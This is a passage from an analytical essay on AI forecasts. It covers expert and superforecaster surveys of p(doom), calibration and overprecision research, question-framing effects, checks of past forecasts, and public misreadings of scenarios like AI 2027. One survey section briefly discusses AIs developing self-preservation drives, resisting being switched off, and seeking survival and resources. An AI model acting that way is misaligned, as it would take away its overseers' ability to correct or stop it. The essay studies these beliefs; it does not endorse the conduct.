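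Karger and colleagues also split the variance of the forecasts by scenario, to see whether the spread comes from not knowing how capable AI will be or from not knowing what capable AI would do to the economy. Only 5.2% lay between the scenarios. That is surprisingly small, and an invented example helps to explain it. Suppose average growth is 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.5% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one, and that within each scenario the forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 points. With the economists' probabilities, overall average growth is about 2.4%, and the variance between scenarios is

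0.39 × (2.0 − 2.4)² + 0.47 × (2.5 − 2.4)² + 0.14 × (3.5 − 2.4)² ≈ 0.24.

The variance within scenarios is 2² = 4, so the differences between scenarios make up less than 6% of the total. Someone who learned today which scenario would come true would still be nearly as unsure about growth as before.

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mostly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and much less about the pace of AI progress. This is probably right but limited, because the scenarios stop at 2030 and the long-run growth forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who agree on the rapid scenario may still expect very different AI in 2045, and the analysis would count that as disagreement about economic effects. It also divides the variance by scenario and not by person, so the 94.8% within scenarios can include both disagreement between economists and each economist's own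 uncertainty.

Forecasts from published models differ at least as much as those of the survey respondents. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite an analysis by Erdil and Besiroglu, which gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can replace human labor throughout the economy.

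GDP forecasts leave out most of what people mean by catastrophe or flourishing, and none of the three scenarios covers whether AI does what people want. The forecasts are good evidence that economists, at least, do not confidently predict an economic explosion by 2050, but they have very little bearing on p(doom).

### Forecasters against AI experts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

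Splitting the variance is misleading here. If the group were one expert at 3% and one superforecaster at 0.38%, disagreement would be about 1% of the pooled variance, because both are nearly certain that AI won't cause extinction. But the expert's estimate is about eight times the superforecaster's, which would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. Comparing the ratio is better for small probabilities. The variance split is more useful for the AI Impacts surveys, where many answers are well above 10%.

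The tournament's gap doesn't seem to extend to ordinary economic questions. In the 2026 study, superforecasters and AI company employees were among the groups with a median growth forecast of 2.5%, and Karger and colleagues found that the groups differed less from one another than people within each group did. So knowing that someone is a superforecaster helps you predict their p(doom) more than their growth forecast, possibly because superforecasters rely on past rates, which exist for growth but not for extinction by AI.

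The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which collects predictions from experts, superforecasters and the public that can later be checked. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. But LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress may not measure probability. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that respondents were asked what percentage of panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of reality.

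When forecasters predict how a panel will split over which scenario occurred, the same answer can come from someone who is certain about the future or someone who is not. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI in 2030 will be halfway between slow and moderate, so the panel will split evenly over what to call it. She answers 50% and 50%, and a reader takes her to be completely unsure which will happen, though she has no doubt. Another forecaster who thinks slow and moderate progress are equally likely, and that everybody will recognize either one, gives the same answer. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking respondents for their own probability of each scenario.

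A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds, showing them a summary of the group's answers so they can revise their own. This reduces disagreement that comes from not having heard each other's reasons, but it can also lead people to agree because they are reluctant to stand out. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts completed three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, if nothing much changes, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical precautions, they judged that five would still exceed 10%, including cyberattacks and weapons, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment.

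Those results are alarming, but the definition of catastrophe includes a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The experts rated only harms, so their answers don't show whether they also expect great benefits.

### Why experts disagree

Most surveys record what experts think about AI risk and not why. In Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 111 academics, engineers and AI safety researchers rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Five of them show where the groups differ most and least:

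| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

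All three groups mildly agreed that advanced AIs will come to want to preserve themselves. They differed far more on whether people could switch such an AI off, and on whether today's methods lead to AGI. Academics tended to agree slightly that AGI is too far away to worry about, while safety researchers disagreed. So the disagreement appears to be mostly about control and how soon the problem arises.

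Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off, and that its risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to develop its own drives, and they want more caution. The beliefs within each worldview tend to go together, but this doesn't show that the experts form two separate camps. Answers to the statement that risks are overstated averaged 3.13, with a standard deviation of 1.19. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed. The answers could come from two groups that mildly disagree, or from people spread along the whole scale.

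The ratings also don't show how unsure each person is. A respondent who picks 3 for "neither agree nor disagree" may be torn, indifferent or quite confident that the truth is in the middle. Agreement scales are useful for finding which beliefs go together, but they can't replace the five numbers Grace and colleagues asked for.

Unfamiliarity might explain some of the disagreement. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This idea, that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like survival and resources, is central to the argument that AI could be dangerous. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts would be a good start. Safety researchers also had a gap, since they knew a little less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

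There are two reasons for caution about this explanation. First, only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship program where Field was a fellow, so the people who knew the concepts best had largely chosen to work on the problem. People who find the risk implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary, which would produce the same correlation even if knowledge had no effect on belief. Second, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament heard the AI experts' arguments for months and still estimated the risk to be far lower than the experts did.

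## Why people's ranges come out too narrow or depend on the question

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, the AI experts, or both were probably surer of their answers than they had reason to be. Psychologists call this overprecision, and they detect it when people's ranges miss the truth too often. They have studied it mostly with trivia questions and weather forecasts, where they can check the answers, so how much it affects forecasts about AI is partly guesswork.

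### Ranges that miss

In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, of Harvard, asked business students to estimate quantities such as American egg production and the tolls collected on the Panama Canal. For each quantity, students wrote down a low value and a high value, chosen so that they thought there was a 1% chance of the truth being below the first and a 1% chance of it being above the second. The truth should have fallen outside that range 2% of the time, but it did so about 43% of the time.

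Even when students gave ranges they were 99.8% sure contained the answer, the ranges missed it about 40% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa also showed some groups how often their ranges had missed, then gave them new questions. The miss rate fell from about a third to about a fifth, still ten times the 2% it should have been. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that misses 43% of the time has to become about three times as wide to miss only 2%.

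How well people's ranges capture the truth also depends on how a researcher asks for them. In a 2004 paper, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman used similar questions, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. When people gave a single 80% range, it contained the answer only about 40% of the time in one experiment. When they set the two ends separately, naming one value they were 90% sure the answer was above and another they were 90% sure it was below, the range contained the answer closer to 60% of the time. People did much better when they only had to choose between two answers and say how sure they were. So someone can have a fairly good sense of how often they pick the right answer and still give ranges that are far too narrow.

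An 80% range that contains the truth only 40% of the time is about 40% as wide as it should be. If AI forecasters are equally overconfident, someone whose 80% interval for transformative AI is 2030 to 2040 should widen it to nearly 25 years. In a forecast of how good or bad AI will be, overprecision means giving too little probability to outcomes far from the expected one. Someone who expects ordinary change would correct it by adding probability to both extinction and paradise, while someone 99% sure of extinction would add it to survival.

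### Why ranges are too narrow

Soll and Klayman found that people who gave a midpoint as well as a range did slightly better. This counts against an old explanation, that ranges are too narrow mainly because people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. If that were the main cause, asking for a best guess first should make ranges narrower.

A more promising explanation is that people think of a few similar cases and treat the spread among them as the whole spread. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson developed a version of this idea in 2007. Suppose you remember how long three past kitchen renovations took, and use the shortest and longest times as your range for a new one. If the new renovation is the same sort of job, it is equally likely to be the shortest, second shortest, second longest or longest of the four, so it has a two in four chance of falling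 outside your range. With *n* remembered cases the chance is 2/(*n* + 1), so you would need 99 of them to get a miss rate of 2%.

AI forecasters have very few similar cases to draw on. Someone who thinks of electricity, nuclear power and the internet, and expects AI's effects to fall between the smallest and the largest of those three, should expect to be wrong half the time. That assumes AI is the same sort of thing as the other three, which many forecasters doubt.

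People also like narrow ranges, even wrong ones. In a 1995 study, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to compare two estimates of federal spending on education, $20 to $40 billion and $18 to $20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, but most people preferred the second estimate. A forecaster whose range for AI runs from disappointment to the end of the world may be well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, but audiences will probably prefer someone who gives a narrower range.

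Finally, some overprecision comes from inconsistency in how wide people make their ranges. Suppose someone's 80% ranges are the right width on average, but half of them are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide. With bell-curve errors, the narrow ones contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of 71%. The average falls below 80% because narrowing a range loses more hits than widening it by the same amount gains. Soll and Klayman found that this inconsistency accounts for some of the misses, but that the main cause is ranges that are too narrow on average.

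### A remedy that uses boxes

In 2010 Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tested a remedy for ranges that are too narrow. For a question such as what a city's high temperature would be in a month, they divided all the possible answers into intervals, asked people to give each interval a probability, and calculated a range from those probabilities. These ranges contained the truth considerably more often than ranges people gave directly, though people were still somewhat too sure. People who had used this method once also gave better ordinary ranges afterward.

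This is probably because people have to consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. The five-category question that Grace and colleagues gave AI researchers has the same effect. Someone who expects AI to be mildly useful still has to enter a number for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which may be one reason so many researchers assigned probability to both extremes.

The way a form divides up the outcomes can lead people to give some of them more probability than they believe is right. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people's probabilities drift toward an even split over whatever categories a form offers. In one study, business students gave a particular school a higher chance of coming top of a magazine's ranking when the form listed only that school and "other" than when it listed several rivals by name. The effect was weaker among people who knew the subject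 well, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping others state probabilities, showed it.

Fox and Clemen think people start from an even split and then don't adjust it enough. A simple formula for this is

stated probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × actual belief,

where *n* is the number of boxes and *w* is the strength of the pull toward an even split. Take someone who believes extinction has a 1% chance, with a *w* of 0.2. On a form with two boxes, "extinction" and "no extinction", they write about 11%. With five boxes they write about 5%, and with ten boxes about 3%.

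The AI researchers' answers partly fit this pattern. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the average probabilities for the five kinds of impact, from best to worst, were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, compared with 20% each for an even split. When Grace and colleagues asked only about extinction or severe disempowerment, which amounts to two boxes, the average was 16.2% instead of 9%. A *w* of 0.24 and an actual average belief of 5.5% would produce both figures:

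0.24 × 20% + 0.76 × 5.5% = 9%, and 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 5.5% = 16.2%.

But the median was 5% on both questions. If the boxes shifted everyone's answers equally, the median should have moved too, so they probably affect only some people. Other differences between the questions may also explain part of the gap. We also can't conclude that the researchers' real p(doom) is 5.5%, because nobody has measured *w* for this question.

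In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 people answered both before and after. Respondents chose from seven boxes. One covered everything under 5%, five covered the range above 20%, and the middle box was "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)". The median answer before the talk was in that middle box. When AI researchers typed a number in answer to a similar question, their median was 5%.

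Kestin and Soares list the boxes as one possible reason for the difference. They also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and asked more than two years later, after a lot of progress in AI. The biggest reason is probably that people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are already worried. Still, the same audience would probably have given a lower median on a form where most of the boxes were below 5%, such as "one in a million" and "one in a thousand".

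### When 50% means "I don't know"

In surveys that ask people to write down probabilities, 50% often appears far more than the numbers around it. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined such surveys in 1999 and concluded that many people were using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" to say that they have no idea, rather than that something is as likely as not. Showing people a scale marked from 0 to 100% reduced the number of 50s.

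A few people who answer 50% because they have no opinion can distort an average. If 90 people think a disaster has a 5% chance and 10 people with no opinion write 50%, the average is 9.5%, while the median stays at 5%. This may help explain why the average p(doom) in surveys of AI researchers is so much higher than the median, though some researchers who say 50% have thought hard about it and mean it.

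The Harvard audience might include both kinds of people. Before the talk, only 17% were very or completely confident in their answer, so many of the 50% answers probably meant something closer to "I don't know". After about an hour of talk and discussion, 28% were that confident, and people who had previously heard only a little about the subject gained the most confidence. Newcomers can learn an argument in an hour, but they are badly placed to judge what the speaker left out.

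Researchers can ask people who say 50% what would move them to 30% or 70%. Someone who means 50% as an estimate should be able to answer, while someone who has no idea might accept any number the researcher suggests. It would help if people who call AI a coin flip, as Irving does, said which they mean.

### The same question in other words

The largest known wording effect on a forecast of extinction comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. When researchers asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that these answers differ by a factor of 750,000. With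 eight billion people alive, that is the difference between 400 million expected deaths and about 530.

The answer people give for the chance of extinction depends on whether they are asked for a percentage or shown examples of unlikely events, such as lightning strikes, and both methods influence the answer. People tend to give percentages in whole numbers, so the smallest answer that comes to mind is 1%. The examples make tiny probabilities easy to imagine, but they also suggest that extinction is similarly unlikely. Most respondents probably had no stable belief for either question to measure.

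The people in that study were college graduates, and Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may protect them somewhat. They also note that researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little. So it seems unlikely that a few examples would bring the experts' answers down to one in millions. But people who already fear AI are more likely to think about it a lot, so the higher median may be due more to that fear than to careful thought.

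Wording also affects the researchers' own answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The pooled forecast gave an even chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, though the answers should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

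The two groups also saw different material before the question. The occupations group had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgeon may make full automation seem further off than thinking about "every task".

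Researchers who named years for fixed probabilities also expected such machines much sooner than those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

| How the researchers forecast it in 2023 | Years until an even chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, naming years for fixed probabilities | 17 |
| All tasks, naming probabilities for fixed years | 34 |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 |
| Their own research area, projected from progress so far | 19 |
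| All occupations | 93 |

The projection comes from Grace and colleagues' question about what fraction of the way to human level each researcher's field had come since they joined it. Nobody knows which version is most accurate. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave an even chance of AI writing a top-40 song within ten years, but those asked for the probability at ten years gave only 27.5%, according to Levermore (2023). A forecaster who wants to know how unsure they are could answer the question both ways on different days. If the answers are 17 and 34 years, their range should probably include both.

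Researchers can also misreport the answers to an unusual question, as happened when LEAP asked its panelists how the panel would vote on slow, moderate and rapid progress. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard objected by comparing the question to asking volcanologists what percentage of their colleagues in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. By then everyone will know, so the vote will be close to 0% or 100%. An expert who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might therefore answer 100%, and one who thinks it has a 49% chance might answer 0%.

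An expert who reports the average vote share they expect would answer 51%, which matches their probability. So we can read the panel's answers as probabilities only if the panelists reported this average, and many probably pictured the most likely vote instead. In December the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose rapid progress.

Bouchard also complained that the slowest option was already fast. It included robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while the Metaculus forecast for such robots was 2032. Connacher Murphy, a researcher at the institute, replied that panelists choose the closest match, so the slow option also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. That is a fair answer about how to count the votes, but a person who sees those three options may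 still conclude that stagnation isn't worth considering, for the same reasons that boxes affect the probabilities people give.

### How forecasts made in 2016 turned out

Many forecasts about AI can already be checked, though not those of extinction or paradise. About six years after the 2016 survey, Levermore looked at 32 of its milestones, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code. He judged that AI had reached 10 of them, and that the researchers' answers had implied about 9.

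His list gives the median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, so we can also check the ranges:

| Chance the researchers gave of the milestone by then | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the outcomes are about as common as the researchers expected, with no sign of huge miss rates like those for egg production. But the figures are medians of many people's answers, which are usually better calibrated than the individual answers. Levermore also judged the outcomes himself, and thought the true number reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

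The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones AI would reach. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. Giving every milestone a 31% chance would have produced the same score, because AI actually reached 31% of them, though nobody could have known that share in advance. The researchers would have scored worse if they had multiplied or divided the time to every milestone by 1.5, so they had the overall pace roughly right. That is more than many people would have expected of forecasts made before language models like ChatGPT existed.

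### The mathematics milestone

One of the 39 tasks in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, without more input from humans. The researchers' pooled forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this within 27 years, or by around 2050, which was later than for any other task.

Three years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about prime numbers, with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge spent about six weeks directing Claude toward certain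 ideas, so the proof doesn't quite meet the condition about human input.

An earlier proof comes closer. On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the one about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents found the proof in 88 hours, working autonomously under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two human mathematicians had developed, but people almost always build on earlier work too.

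How surprised the researchers should have been depends on their whole range, not only the median of 27 years. For machines that can do every task, their pooled forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. If the curve for the mathematics milestone had the same shape, scaled to a median of 27 years, it would have reached 10% in about 2028. On that estimate, both proofs came before the 10% point, and so outside the 80% interval. Grace and colleagues also defined a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried, so by their definition AI may have reached the milestone as early as 2025.

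One early arrival doesn't show that the range was too narrow. With 39 tasks, about four should arrive before their 10% dates even if every range is the right width, and this one attracts attention because the forecast missed by so much. The evidence would be much stronger if many other tasks had also arrived before their 10% dates. But tasks that depend on the same advances tend to arrive early together, so even then the researchers might have made only one mistake.

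A wider forecast did better. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 18 forecasters had a median of August 2035 for a similar event, and their middle 50% ran from before 2030 to October 2044. They gave 27% to dates before 2030. The question requires the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the event may not count for a while yet. If a journal publishes one of the proofs before 2030, that won't be very surprising under this forecast.

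### Recent forecasts, good and bad

Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

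As a reader of that article pointed out, the test had only 15 problems at the time, so each was worth almost seven points and 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Going from one problem to five is impressive, but a little luck could account for some of it. The panelists also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030. An average of all the panelists' distributions would have given the result a much higher probability than the median forecast did.

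The other evidence is more mixed. Epoch AI reviewed a survey, taken around the end of 2024, in which 421 people forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance.

| What they forecast | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
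|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
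| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% while the survey was still open, and about two-thirds of the forecasters answered after that. They still predicted the rest of the increase very well. The forecasts were too low on Cybench, partly because some forecasters expected AI companies to avoid reporting strong hacking skills, and a little too high on SWE-bench Verified.

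Forecasters made their biggest mistake on revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from its true level at the end of 2024. Even a forecaster who started from that level and tripled it would have predicted only $19 billion. One forecaster reviewed her survey answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too high on the tests and much too low on revenue.

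People who choose to publish predictions seem to make the opposite mistake to LEAP's panel. *2025 in AI predictions* found that specific predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI's abilities. The predictions were a convenience sample, and people are more likely to publish a bold prediction than a dull one, so this may not apply to forecasters in general. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project judged its own forecast's description of coding agents broadly accurate. But the forecast had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead was between zero and two months.

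These errors go in both directions, so moving every AI forecast earlier or later wouldn't fix them. Making the ranges wider would help more, but most of these reviews compare only the median forecast with the result, and the median can be right even if everyone's range is far too narrow. To test the ranges, researchers need to ask each person for an 80% interval on many questions and count how often the actual result falls inside.

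Accurate forecasts of test scores also don't settle the larger questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that it would be naive to conclude that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030 because the forecasters as a group were about right on the tests and had a median of 2030. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 tended to predict lower scores than the others, but were about as accurate. As Epoch AI points out, a person can also expect human-level AI to come late because they think high scores are a poor measure of progress toward it, and no forecast of a score can show whether that is right.

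## Why people misread wide forecasts

Even when a forecaster avoids all these errors and publishes a good wide forecast, other people often misread it. Psychologists have studied such misreadings mostly with weather forecasts, charts and small gambles.

### A range becomes a single prediction

In 2013 Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn published experiments in which people read forecasts of the day's high temperature and the night's low. A bracket around each forecast temperature marked the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature, and a prominent key explained every number. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review of this research, 36% of participants thought the bracket showed the change in temperature between day and night, with the daytime high at the top and the nighttime low at the bottom.

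Mistaking one end of a temperature range for the forecast itself affected people's decisions about whether to issue heat or freeze warnings. Suppose the forecast low for tonight is 36°F, with a range from 30°F to 42°F. Someone who reads 30°F as the forecast low will expect a freeze, though the forecaster thinks there is only about a 20% chance of one.

Savelli and Joslyn first assumed they had drawn the bracket badly. They tried broken lines and blurred ends, which experts recommend for showing uncertainty. They also turned the bracket around, put the key inside it, and drew a separate line connecting the day's high to the night's low. People kept making the mistake at about the same rate. When they gave the same numbers in words, without the picture, 94% of participants understood them. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, also found that the mistake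 disappeared without the picture.

A likely explanation is that one outcome is easier to think about than several outcomes that each have a probability, so people may settle on the easier reading before they notice another. A third of the professional weather forecasters in one study read stronger colors on a map of the chance of rain as heavier rain. Forecasts in words can be misread too. Most people in a German study thought a 30% chance of rain meant that it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. The equivalent mistake about AI would be to hear a 10% chance of extinction as a prediction that a tenth of humanity will die.

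People who saw ranges still made better decisions than people who saw only a best forecast. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* reports that they were also better at spotting unreliable forecasts. So the risk of misreading isn't a good reason to publish only one number.

AI forecasts are often reduced to a single date. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites Kokotajlo's median, which was four years away at the time. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean something like three to five, though Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from about one year to 25. Ord says most people treat a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope that people will understand it as a median.

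This is only Ord's impression, and the weather experiments count partly against it. Savelli and Joslyn's participants expected a wider range of temperatures when they saw only the best forecast than when they saw the 80% range. But people have learned from a lifetime of wrong weather forecasts to allow for error, and they have no such experience with forecasts of transformative AI.

### How people read *AI 2027*

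The best-known case is the scenario *AI 2027*, whose title gives Kokotajlo's modal year. When it came out in April 2025, his median for AGI was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team had kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change".

In January 2026, after the team published a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for when AI might destroy humanity. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said the team now expected AI to write code on its own in the early 2030s rather than 2027. According to Inc's headline, he predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, though even in the scenario's bad ending this happens in 2030.

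AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that some of these stories implied the team had once been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median, which makes a forecast seem to move even if it hasn't. Several also took dates from the model's website for Kokotajlo's own, when the site was using Lifland's assumptions. The size of the delay depends on which values a reader compares:

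| What the reader compares | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode with new mode | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Old median with new median | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | End of 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. But the delay of two or three years was small compared with the earlier shift in his median, from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

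The team had emphasized its uncertainty several times in the scenario and has since added a paragraph about it to the foreword. But it chose a single year as the title, which many more people would read than the foreword, so it's hard to blame readers entirely for misreading the forecast. We also can't tell from the headlines how ordinary people understood the scenario, since an editor may know that a forecast is uncertain and still prefer a sharp headline.

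Ord expects some people to consider the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes without incident. That would be unfair to Kokotajlo, because his forecast implies that 2027 will probably be uneventful.

Vague wording doesn't solve the problem. The review of uncertainty research cites experiments in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%. For "possible", their answers had two peaks, one near 5% and the other near 55%. So if a researcher says that human extinction is possible, some listeners will take that to mean it is very unlikely, and others that it is slightly more likely than not.

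### Two camps

People also simplify a range of possibilities by sorting it into two groups. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes six studies of this tendency by the psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil. In one, 605 people each read 17 claims on a topic and then summarized the evidence. For example, they might read that one group of scientists had found that a medication makes people twice as likely to feel hungry, and that another group had found that it makes them four times less likely to.

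Fisher and Keil calculated an "imbalance score", the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, ignoring how strong each claim was. People's summaries tended to follow this score. Suppose nine claims say people are 2 times more likely to feel hungry and eight say they are 4 times less likely. The average effect (a geometric mean, because these are ratios) is that people are about 25% less likely to feel hungry, but the imbalance score is 9 − 8 = +1, which points the other way.

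*The Binary Bias* concludes that people notice which side the evidence is on but give the wrong weight to how extreme it is. The researchers found this tendency with bar charts, pie charts, dot plots, menu prices and factories' carbon emissions. The first claim people saw also influenced their summaries. All six studies come from the same two researchers, and none was about forecasts of AI.

If people read AI forecasts this way, they will confuse some very different ones. The milder forecast here is another invented one:

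| Long-run impact | The invented forecast | A milder forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 10% | 0% |
| Bad | 10% | 20% |
| Neutral | 15% | 15% |
| Good | 30% | 65% |
| Extremely good | 35% | 0% |
| Good side minus bad side | +45 points | +45 points |

A reader who remembers only the balance would call both forecasters optimists, though one puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% and the other at zero. The "ordinary change" forecaster, who puts 60% on a neutral outcome, has a balance of −10 points and would count as a pessimist.

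The same forecast can make a person sound like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on the question. The hopeful researchers in the 2023 survey who still gave extinction or something comparable at least a 5% chance sound like optimists if you ask which outcomes are more likely, and like pessimists if you ask for their p(doom). Axios lists Elon Musk's p(doom) of around 20% alongside AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, even though Musk's figure means he thinks humanity is about four times as likely to escape doom as not.

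eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) calls Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer". He is certainly very worried, but the scenario he co-wrote doesn't divide neatly into doom and paradise. If people align AI successfully in *AI 2027*, a small group of technology tycoons and American officials ends up with most of the power, and humanity starts to colonize space. Astral Codex Ten's introduction describes the result as a kind of "technofeudalism".

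Ord points out that two people with the same forecast can also sound like opponents. One stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter so much. The other says it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than a few. Both statements are true of Ord's own distribution, and he thinks much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution.

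### Small chances of extreme outcomes

In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. 35% chose the kiss when they were certain to get what they chose, and 70% chose it when they had a 1% chance of getting it. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that when an outcome stirs strong feelings, people respond to the thought that it might happen and pay less attention to how likely it is. If this holds for extinction, a p(doom) of 1% might alarm people nearly as much as one of 20%.

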